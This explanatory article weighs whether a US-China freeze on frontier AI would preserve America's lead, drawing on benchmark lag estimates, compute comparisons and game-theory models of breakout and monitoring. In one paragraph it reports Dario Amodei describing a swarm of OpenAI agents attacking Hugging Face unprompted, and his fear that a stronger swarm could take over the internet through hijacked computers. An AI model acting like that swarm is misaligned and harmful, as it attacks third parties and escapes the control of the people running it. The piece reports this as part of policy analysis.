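# Would a freeze on frontier AI lock in the American lead over China?

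## What a freeze is and why it might fix or erase a lead

A freeze on frontier AI is a binding halt or cap on the development of AI models more capable than today's best. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability reached at a given date. In late 2026, these are the newest systems from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are some months behind. Most arguments for a freeze concern safety, because a freeze would give developers and governments time to learn how to control very capable systems. But the United States would enter a freeze ahead of China, and people disagree about whether it would still be ahead when the freeze ended.

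Companies train a frontier model by running text, computer code and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers improve. Training compute is the total calculation this takes, and more of it usually produces a more capable model. Compute comes from chips, buildings and electricity, which inspectors can count far more easily than they can judge the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Running a finished model for customers, which engineers call inference, also takes chips, often the same ones, so a rule against training would not necessarily leave data centres idle.

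### Three designs

A freeze can bind one country or two, and it can reach only the largest training runs or the research behind them as well.

| Design | What it stops | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral slowdown | Some or all of the leading country's work on more capable models | Everything the rival does; chip building and adoption in both countries |
| Training-only freeze | Training runs above a set amount of compute | Research on better methods, smaller training runs, chip building, adoption |
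| Full freeze | Large training runs, and research aimed at more capable models | Adoption of existing models; chip building, unless the terms also limit it |

The last two rows assume both countries take part. Adoption means the spread of AI use through a country's firms, government and armed forces. It continues under all three designs because people may keep using existing models.

Actual proposals are more complicated. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, sets out several ways for the US government to slow American companies. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies would have to devote all their compute to serving outside customers, leaving none for training. Even then, the group notes, staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run, and companies could stockpile data for later training. A looser version would reserve at least 70% of compute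 for customers and 25% for safety research with published results, leaving about 5% for building better models. Another rule would make companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it to help with AI research.

Rules that still allow some training are slowdowns, now usually called "pacing." Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses the word to mean running frontier research and development below full speed while companies keep deploying AI. Daniel Eth, whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to it.

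What a freeze leaves unrestricted can matter as much to the American lead as what it stops. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* splits that lead into compute, models and applications. A freeze only on training would directly affect only models, so the United States could keep adding chips and China could keep putting AI into its factories. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, and reasons that the United States could run roughly nine times as much AI even if the two countries' models were equally good. Chips would also affect what happens when a freeze ends. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave a lot of compute unused for building better models, and that this surplus could drive very fast progress once the agreement dissolved. Presumably the country with the larger surplus would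 move faster.

### Two claims about the lead

One claim is that a mutual freeze keeps the leader ahead. If the United States and China stopped on the same day, the American models would stay better and China would give up its chance to overtake them. Beijing has voiced a similar suspicion. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, said an American call for a slowdown was an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

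Lock-in is an advantage that lasts through a freeze and after it because the rival is not allowed to close the gap. A freeze would lock in the American lead only if it required each country to stop where it stands. If the agreement instead set a single ceiling at the level of the world's best model, China could build up to that ceiling, and the American lead in models would disappear. A ceiling on training compute would have a similar effect, because a country below it could train larger models until it reached the limit. Under a training-only freeze, that country could also improve its methods.

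The opposing view is that stopping gives the follower time to catch up. Leavy (2026) takes this view in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a common intuition that if the United States slows, China will continue at about the same rate and eventually lead. The article disputes this, arguing that Chinese laboratories owe part of their speed to American work and would slow down too.

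People who expect a freeze to lock in the American lead tend to picture both countries stopping, while people who expect China to gain tend to picture the United States stopping alone. These predictions often concern different designs, so someone can believe both without contradiction. The harder disagreement is over a training-only freeze, in which both countries accept a limit but the country that is behind still has legal ways to improve.

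### Gap, lag and catch-up time

Estimates of the American lead come in different units, and swapping one for another gives wrong answers about a freeze. In an invented example, a common test scores each country's best model, and progress is steady between the dates shown. The leader stops in month 7 while the follower continues.

| Month | Leader's best model | Follower's best model |
|---|---|---|
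| 0 | 140 | 130 |
| 7 (leader stops) | 150 | 140 |
| 19 | 150 | 150 |

In month 7 the capability gap, the difference in measured ability on one date, is 10 points. The calendar lag is seven months, because the follower's best model now scores 140, as the leader's did in month 0. The catch-up time, how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped advancing, is twelve months.

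Catching up takes longer than the lag in this example because the leader has stopped producing new work to imitate. After month 7, the follower has to find the next steps itself. The AI Futures Project likewise puts the raw American lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely. Both of ChinaTalk's figures are calendar lags, the second a hypothetical one, so 14 months is not an estimate of catch-up time. None of these numbers is a direct measurement. A follower whose chip supply was growing quickly might also catch up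 in less time than the lag.

The gap and the catch-up time are more useful than calendar lag for judging a freeze. If both countries in the example stopped in month 7, the gap would stay at 10 points, but the lag would grow by a month every month even though neither country was building anything. If only the leader stopped, the follower would be within a point of it by month 18 but still more than eleven months behind by the calendar.

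### Spending the lead

A leader in AI can slow down only so far before it loses its lead. The clearest statement of this dilemma is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. AI has begun to help build its own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he thinks progress has sped up drastically since about the summer. He also points to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

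Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He is not asking for a freeze, and writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators with employee-like access would check that they had. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Until that coordination succeeded, only the leading side would be slowing down.

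*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's argument that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold. If they slow by more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead. Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He argues that those projects would run the risks that American companies were taking care to prevent, and that if they came through safely they could dominate democracies militarily. On this view, the leader can use months of lead for months of safety work, but once the lead runs out it must return to full speed or accept second place.

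The argument also calls for protecting the lead in the meantime. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei wants the United States and its allies to restrict sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and prevent the theft of model weights. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds measures against unauthorised distillation. Amodei thinks such steps could widen the lead over three to five years. His company, Anthropic, had similarly argued in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute and that their task is largely to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

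Security may affect the American lead more than speed does. The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from able to keep out a hostile state, so if they race to build superhuman systems, China could steal those systems right after they are built. Slowing down while tightening security might therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when superhuman systems arrive.

Even so, the lead appears to leave little time for a slowdown. Amodei hopes for a year or two, while the AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown by the United States alone can gain about a year at most. Chip restrictions might add to the lead, but over three to five years, and the danger Amodei describes could arrive within one. ChinaTalk and Parrack are more optimistic, because slower American progress would give Chinese laboratories less to copy and the American advantage in chips would remain. Bauschard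 makes a more basic objection, that Amodei never establishes what it means to lead. A country can be ahead in difficult mathematics and behind in robotics or manufacturing, and a gap in capability matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. Without a definition, a government following the plan would have trouble knowing when it had used up its lead.

An agreement with China would loosen the constraint, because China would slow down too. In Kumari's account, the options Amodei considers range from a ban on certain dangerous uses, through testing for acute risks and a global standards body, to a possible limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thinks a limit on the overall rate of development would be much harder to reach, because the incentive to break it could be enormous. Any agreement would need either strong verification or terms so modest that breaking them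 would not give the violator an existential military advantage.

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet next by November, and to a communication channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November added an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI, though according to VOA it appeared in no written statement. The meeting also produced a promise of "joint guardrails", but Trump gave no details (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026). The two governments announced no limit on the development of more capable models.

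## How far ahead the United States is, and in which direction the gap is moving

Independent estimates from 2026 put China's best AI models roughly four to nine months behind America's, though most of them cover only models that companies have released. It is harder to establish whether the lead is growing or shrinking, but this matters at least as much for a freeze, because a country has an additional reason to stop development if it expects to lose its lead.

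### The lag in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it measures China's lag as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

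Epoch's data for this comparison end in December 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, a capability gap of about nine points. No Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, so the lag was about eight months. But the scores are uncertain. Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, and its upper end overlaps the range for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

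A newer comparison measures open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, against all others. It roughly approximates the national gap, since nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the best American ones closed. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open model trailed by an average of four months and eight index points. The four-month figure is generous to open models, because Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If an open model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. The approximation may also be getting less accurate, because Chinese laboratories seem to be starting to keep their best models proprietary, according to Anthropic.

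*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, compares models only on hacking. It used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and a set of simulated networks that a model must attack step by step. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

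The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models more broadly. It uses a statistical method from school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where the function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

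In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, and placed it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. V4 Pro's ability score was 800, while OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times as good. Two months later, the lag looked shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. In hacking, it put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, and AISI found the same on its short tasks.

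These figures differ partly because the groups measure the lag at different times. A follower's lag grows every day until it releases a better model, then drops. AISI and CAISI compare release dates, so they measure the lag just after it drops. Epoch averages the lag over every day, including those between releases, so it would report a longer lag for the same rate of progress.

### Why the measurements disagree

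CAISI's April results show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
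| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |

The mathematics tests are saturated. Good models already answer nearly every question correctly, so the scores no longer distinguish between them. An average that gives these tests a lot of weight will show a small gap even if the models differ widely on other tasks.

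The same problem affects gaps expressed as percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put the gap at 6%, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. But in November the best Chinese model scored 47 points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, 28% below the best American model's 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the tests are, and it cannot be converted into months. SPAR, a research programme, found in March 2026 that the measured gap varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

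Tuning models to tests also makes followers look closer than they are. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro roughly matched American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had committed to its own list of tests before seeing the results, estimated the lag at eight months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models do, and suspects that open-model developers work harder to raise their scores on public tests.

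This does not mean that Chinese companies are less honest about their results. SPAR compared developers' own scores with independent scores for the same models and found the developers' scores about five percentage points too high on average, with no significant difference between the countries. SPAR was checking the accuracy of reported scores, whereas CAISI and Epoch examine how well a public score carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Keeping tests secret also does not explain every gap in the table, since the hacking test with the widest gap is public.

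Unreleased models, by contrast, can make the American lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026. In CAISI's July results, on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. The American lead on this test was therefore 20 points counting only public models, and 36 points with Mythos Preview included. A freeze would let companies keep models they had already trained, so the larger figure is closer to the lead it would preserve. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, and outsiders cannot test those either.

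### The wider gap in computing power

The United States is much further ahead in chips than in models. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that found Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Parrack estimates the present advantage at nine to one.

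The Huawei comparison covers one year's production, whereas a country's installed stock has built up over several years and includes imports. It leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which add to the American side, and the foreign chips that Chinese companies use. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Nvidia's output also includes chips sold to customers outside the United States. A ratio of 25 to 1 in production is therefore compatible with a ratio nearer 10 to 1 in what each country can use.

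Individual training runs show a similar imbalance. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train V4 Pro in 2026, less than half of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years earlier. The American company xAI used about fifty times as much as DeepSeek to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, though Epoch calls that estimate speculative. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of the compute, partly through better methods and partly, according to American officials, by copying.

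The gap in chips may predict better than any benchmark which country would advance faster after a freeze ended, though it does not produce a proportional gap in AI ability.

### Is the lead shrinking?

Several measures moved in China's favour up to the summer of 2026. AISI found that open models were six to ten months behind in hacking for most of 2025, but in July 2026 it estimated four to seven months. Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June, but was down to 9% in May and 6% in June. Stanford University's AI institute was among those who thought China seemed to be erasing the American lead this year, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

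China also has more companies near the frontier than it used to. CAISI noted this in November 2025, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, took the lead among Chinese developers with Kimi K2 Thinking. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index. With several capable Chinese companies competing, the American lead is less likely to widen if one of them stumbles.

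By mid-September, newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 from third to ninth, and Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University described the gap to The Korea Times as "narrow and fragile". A joint test by the British and American institutes in July had already found a weakness that the ranking did not show. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved attacking a browser component, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. The institutes call these results preliminary, and they used few benchmarks. By July, Kimi K3 had not matched the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI had cautioned that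 the narrower gap it found for GLM-5.2 did not predict whether open models would match those jumps.

The longer trend was already in dispute in May. The Decoder pointed out that CAISI's chart of national frontiers showed the American lead widening over time, while Artificial Analysis's index showed it roughly constant. The Decoder added that CAISI, a government body, probably has a political agenda.

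By late November the evidence suggested that the American lead was growing. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, whereas a September estimate for open-weight models was three to six months. Washington had tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. American companies had also made their models harder to copy. However, Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones, so the 18-point gap it reported between American and Chinese models is partly due to that change.

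Anthropic makes the fullest case that the lead can grow. Its May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States stops chip smuggling and offshore access, limits copying and speeds up adoption. American models end up 12 to 24 months ahead, so a breakthrough in 2028 would reach China only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls. Chinese models stay a few months behind, and China may gain the overall advantage by putting them to use faster.

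The larger lead would arise because laboratories use compute for research as well as training. Those with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods sooner, and their advantage should compound as models take over more of the research. Anthropic offers the scenarios as illustrations of what policy could do, so the 12 to 24 months are not a forecast. It also has a commercial interest in the measures it recommends, which would hold back the cheaper Chinese models it competes with and promote American AI abroad. The United States has so far had a large advantage in chips but a lead of only months. Anthropic blames the workarounds for that, but if Chinese laboratories owe more of their progress to their own methods than Anthropic believes, closing the workarounds would widen the gap by less.

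### When a leader gains from a freeze

Suppose the United States and China agree to a full freeze that holds each country where it stands, and each government cares only about its position relative to the other. Let G₀ be today's gap, and let G₁ be the gap a government would expect without a freeze on the date the freeze would end. The agreement keeps the gap at G₀, so the leader gains G₀ − G₁, which is positive only if it expects its lead to shrink. The follower gains G₁ − G₀, which is positive only if it expects to fall further behind.

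In Epoch's December 2025 figures, the gap was about nine points and the lag about eight months, so each month of lag corresponded to roughly one point. The table applies that rate to a freeze lasting until 2028.

| Expected lag in 2028 without a freeze | Expected gap | Gap under the freeze | Effect on the US position | Effect on China's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (the lead erodes) | 4 points | 9 points | Gains 5 | Loses 5 |
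| 8 months (no change) | About 9 points | 9 points | None | None |
| 12 to 24 months (Anthropic's larger lead) | 12 to 24 points | 9 points | Loses 3 to 15 | Gains 3 to 15 |

If the measurements from the first half of 2026 are reliable, a freeze would therefore probably help the American position. Under Anthropic's more favourable scenario, it would probably weaken that position, and China would probably want it. Chinese suspicion that a freeze would protect American dominance makes sense if Beijing expects to close the gap without one.

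If the United States and China had the same forecast, they could not both want a freeze for its effect on their relative position, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Both could want it if each was pessimistic about its own prospects, with Washington expecting China to catch up and Beijing expecting to fall further behind. Both would refuse if each was confident. They would also prefer different dates. China would do best to freeze just after a strong release of its own, as in July 2026, when Kimi K3 ranked third. By September, when Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth, the same agreement would have suited the United States better.

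Uncertainty about the future gap complicates the rule. If Washington thinks gaps of four points and 24 points are equally likely, the average is 14, more than today's nine, so under the simple rule it should refuse a freeze. But if it fears losing the lead much more than it values a larger one, it could reasonably accept a freeze as insurance. The available measurements do not show which trend will last, so the decision could depend on Washington's attitude to risk.

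The calculation also depends on the freeze keeping the gap at G₀. Under a single ceiling or a training-only freeze, China could narrow the gap, so the United States would have to compare G₁ with the smaller gap that remained. If China closed the gap completely, a leader concerned only with position would accept the freeze only if it expected to fall behind without it.

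## How the gap changes when one country stops and when both stop

Whether a freeze holds the gap at today's level depends on how the follower makes progress. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, analyzes what happens when the leader stops alone and when both countries stop together. Each month in the model, the follower's own research adds an amount of capability, *a*, and spillover from the leader closes a share, *d*, of the remaining gap.

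### A leader that stops alone

Suppose the leader halts all work on better models and the follower carries on. If the gap is G, it is shrinking at a rate of a + dG a month. The sum is easier with a/d added to the gap, because G + a/d shrinks at a steady rate d, like a bank balance that loses a fixed percentage. The follower has caught up when only a/d is left. By then the total has fallen by a factor of 1 + u, where u = dG/a, and the time this takes is

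T = ln(1 + u) / d

The number u compares spillover with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, both countries were moving at a + dG a month, so the calendar lag was G/(a + dG). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

T / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

When a follower learns almost nothing from the leader, u is near zero and catching up takes about as long as the lag. The ratio of catch-up time to lag rises with u. At u = 3.9 it is 4.9 × 1.589 / 3.9, or about 2.0, so a six-month lag takes about twelve months to close.

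The table applies these values to an invented gap of ten points. Spillover then closes about 13% of the gap each month.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left (points) | Own research (points a month) | Spillover (points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.34 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |

Spillover fades as the gap narrows because the follower has less left to learn. The follower closes almost seven points in the first six months and only three in the next six, when more of its progress has to come from its own research. This pattern depends on knowledge leaking out gradually. If the follower stole the weights of the leader's best model, it could close the gap in models immediately.

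The formula also treats the follower's own research speed as constant. Gan's main results come from a fuller version in which research speeds up. This version begins when the leader has an AI system that automates machine learning engineering and ends when a system surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Both countries' compute doubles every six months, and research becomes ten times as productive between the two milestones. The follower starts six months behind and closes 10.6% of the gap each month through spillover, which initially accounts for 81% of its progress.

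Gan got the 81% by taking the lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and solving for the spillover share that would fit them, so it is not evidence about how much China relies on American work. The AI Futures Project offered the catch-up time as a judgement and published no derivation. Under the simple formula, a twelve-month catch-up time implies a spillover share of 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight. With a six-month lag and an eight-month catch-up time, the share would be about 45%. The formula can be used to check whether someone's estimates are consistent with each other, but not whether they are right.

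If the catch-up time starts at twelve months, a 10% cut in the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months, and so does a 10% cut in spillover. In the fuller model, slowing the follower's research by a quarter raises the catch-up time to 13.5 months, and halving spillover raises it to 14.9 months.

### A leader that slows down

If the leader slows to a steady speed v instead of halting, the gap moves towards (v − a)/d, the level at which the two countries advance equally fast. The follower never overtakes as long as v is at least a. If v is less than a, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches the final milestone first.

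In the ten-point example, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's former speed. The leader could therefore slow by almost 80% and stay ahead indefinitely, but only barely. If the leader slowed to half speed, the gap would settle at 3.7 points and the catch-up time would fall from twelve months to 6.8. A government that watched only who was ahead would miss how much its lead had shrunk.

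Gan also uses the fuller model to test specific rules, including the AI Futures Project's proposal to leave 5% of compute for building better AI models. The leader spends half its compute on this work at full speed.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Shortest catch-up time along the way (months) | Global chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 9.9 | 80% |
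| Spends 5% of compute on better models and 25% on safety | 4.5 | 41% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 3.9 | 87% |
| Keeps monthly risk under a ceiling | 1.5 | 97% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 0 | 29% |

The leader stays ahead under all five, though only barely after the twelve-month pause. The rule on older models and the risk ceiling do worse than no slowdown. They slow the leader mainly in the last months, when its systems are most capable, so the follower can catch up, with systems that are equally dangerous but backed by less safety research.

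The risk figures rest on two strong assumptions: that full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either one finishes. If each country instead remained dangerous until it finished, the twelve-month pause would leave a 94% chance of catastrophe.

### When both countries stop

Gan assumes that in a mutual full freeze the follower also stops adopting the leader's methods, so the gap stays the same. Adoption might be harder to police than training. But unless the terms also limit chip building, both countries keep adding compute, and a country that decided to cheat could use that compute.

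A breakout is a return to development, secret or open, while the other country still observes the freeze. The response window is the time the other country has to respond before it loses its position. If the follower breaks out, Gan sets the window equal to the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own work. The response window differs from "breakout time", which the glossary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines as the time a country would need to develop dangerous capabilities, regardless of its rival's progress.

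If the follower broke the freeze on its first day, it would reach the leader's level in 12 months. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The follower's compute quadruples each year, which Gan assumes doubles its potential research speed. The catch-up time falls by less than half each year because part of the follower's progress comes from spillover, which does not grow with its stock of chips.

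Inspectors who needed ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the freeze but too slow a year later, even though the test scores of both countries' models would not have changed.

If the agreement also stopped the growth of compute, the window in this model would not shrink. Under a training-only freeze, the window would probably shrink faster, because researchers would keep improving their methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

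More compute also speeds up development after a freeze. After a 36-month freeze, the leader would complete in 3.6 months the development that would have taken 18 months at the outset, so the freeze would delay the final milestone by less than two years. Gan proves in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that a pause at the start delays the end by less than its own length if compute keeps growing. The AI Futures Project's worry about unused compute follows from the same arithmetic.

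### Why the agreement fails in month 18.9

A shorter window gives inspectors less time to find a breakout, so they have to look harder. Gan uses a small game-theory model to work out how hard they must look and whether both governments would pay for that much inspection.

The payoffs are in arbitrary units and are the same for both countries. Each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one country breaks the freeze and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each would do better by cheating alone.

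With monitoring, the value of cheating depends on whether inspectors find the breakout in time. If they do, the other country restarts and the cheat gets 1.0, the value of a race. If they don't, it gets 3.2. With a probability p of timely discovery, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so p must be at least 32% to make complying the better choice.

Suppose discoveries come at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m = 0.383/w. Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed for a 32% chance. Each country loses 27 × m from monitoring and will accept a loss of at most 1.5, its gain from avoiding the race. So the highest rate they will support is 1.5/27, or one discovery every 18 months on average. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.89 months for the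 chance to reach 32%, and the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months in month 18.9.

| Month of the freeze | Catch-up time after a breakout (months) | Average time to discovery needed (months) | Value of complying, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

By month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would be so burdensome that both countries would prefer racing, which has a payoff of 1.0.

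This is a low standard of safety. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive in the game, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would require six times as much monitoring from the first day, which would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. A government that wanted assurance and did not trust its rival to respond to incentives would find no acceptable agreement in this example.

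### Closer rivals have less time

The freeze is more fragile if the follower can make strong progress through its own research. Gan keeps the six-month lag but varies how much of the follower's progress comes from that research. The first column compares the speed of the follower's own research with the leader's full speed at the same level of capability.

| Follower's own research speed (leader = 1) | Initial progress from spillover | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month the agreement holds |
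|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (main example) | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 | Never |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | 0% | 4.4 | Never |

In the last row, deterring a breakout takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If the two countries also had equally good models, either would be ahead as soon as it cheated, so how long an agreement lasted would depend on how large a lead had to be to be decisive. An agreement could last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead required the equivalent of a year's progress at full speed, but none would hold if six months' progress was enough.

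The main example probably makes China too weak. It assumes that the follower does only as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Parrack's estimate of a nine-to-one American advantage would give China about 11%. On Gan's assumption about returns to compute, that would support research at a third of the American speed, which falls between the table's second and third rows. China would then catch up in eight or nine months, and the agreement would fail somewhere between month 2.5 and month 8. This rough conversion treats the two countries' methods and research budgets as otherwise alike. However, the example may overstate how fast China's compute would grow. Gan assumes equal growth in both countries, but production figures that Anthropic cites suggest that Chinese chipmaking is falling further behind. Slower growth would delay the build-up of China's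 breakout capacity.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. Modest changes to the inputs greatly change when the agreement would end. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold through month 31.8, after which a breakout could not succeed before the 36-month freeze was due to end. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would never start. If the leader needed two months to restart, the agreement would end earlier, at month 10.9. Committing both countries to equal safety research would extend it to month 25.5, because complying would then be safer and worth more. These results do not establish whether an agreement could last the five years envisaged in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed pause by the United States and China.

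The assumptions about danger matter even more. For the game, Gan picked a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries comply and 40% if both race. The fuller model gives 2.3% and 80%. If a race is that dangerous, a country that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join it, so its threat to restart would not be believable until after 6.1 months of safety research. By month 10.4, monitoring would cost too much. The agreement could therefore hold for about four months between those points.

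The leader could also cheat, and a Chinese government would presumably care most about that. Gan assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond. If that time also shrank as American compute grew, the agreement could end in month 12.4.

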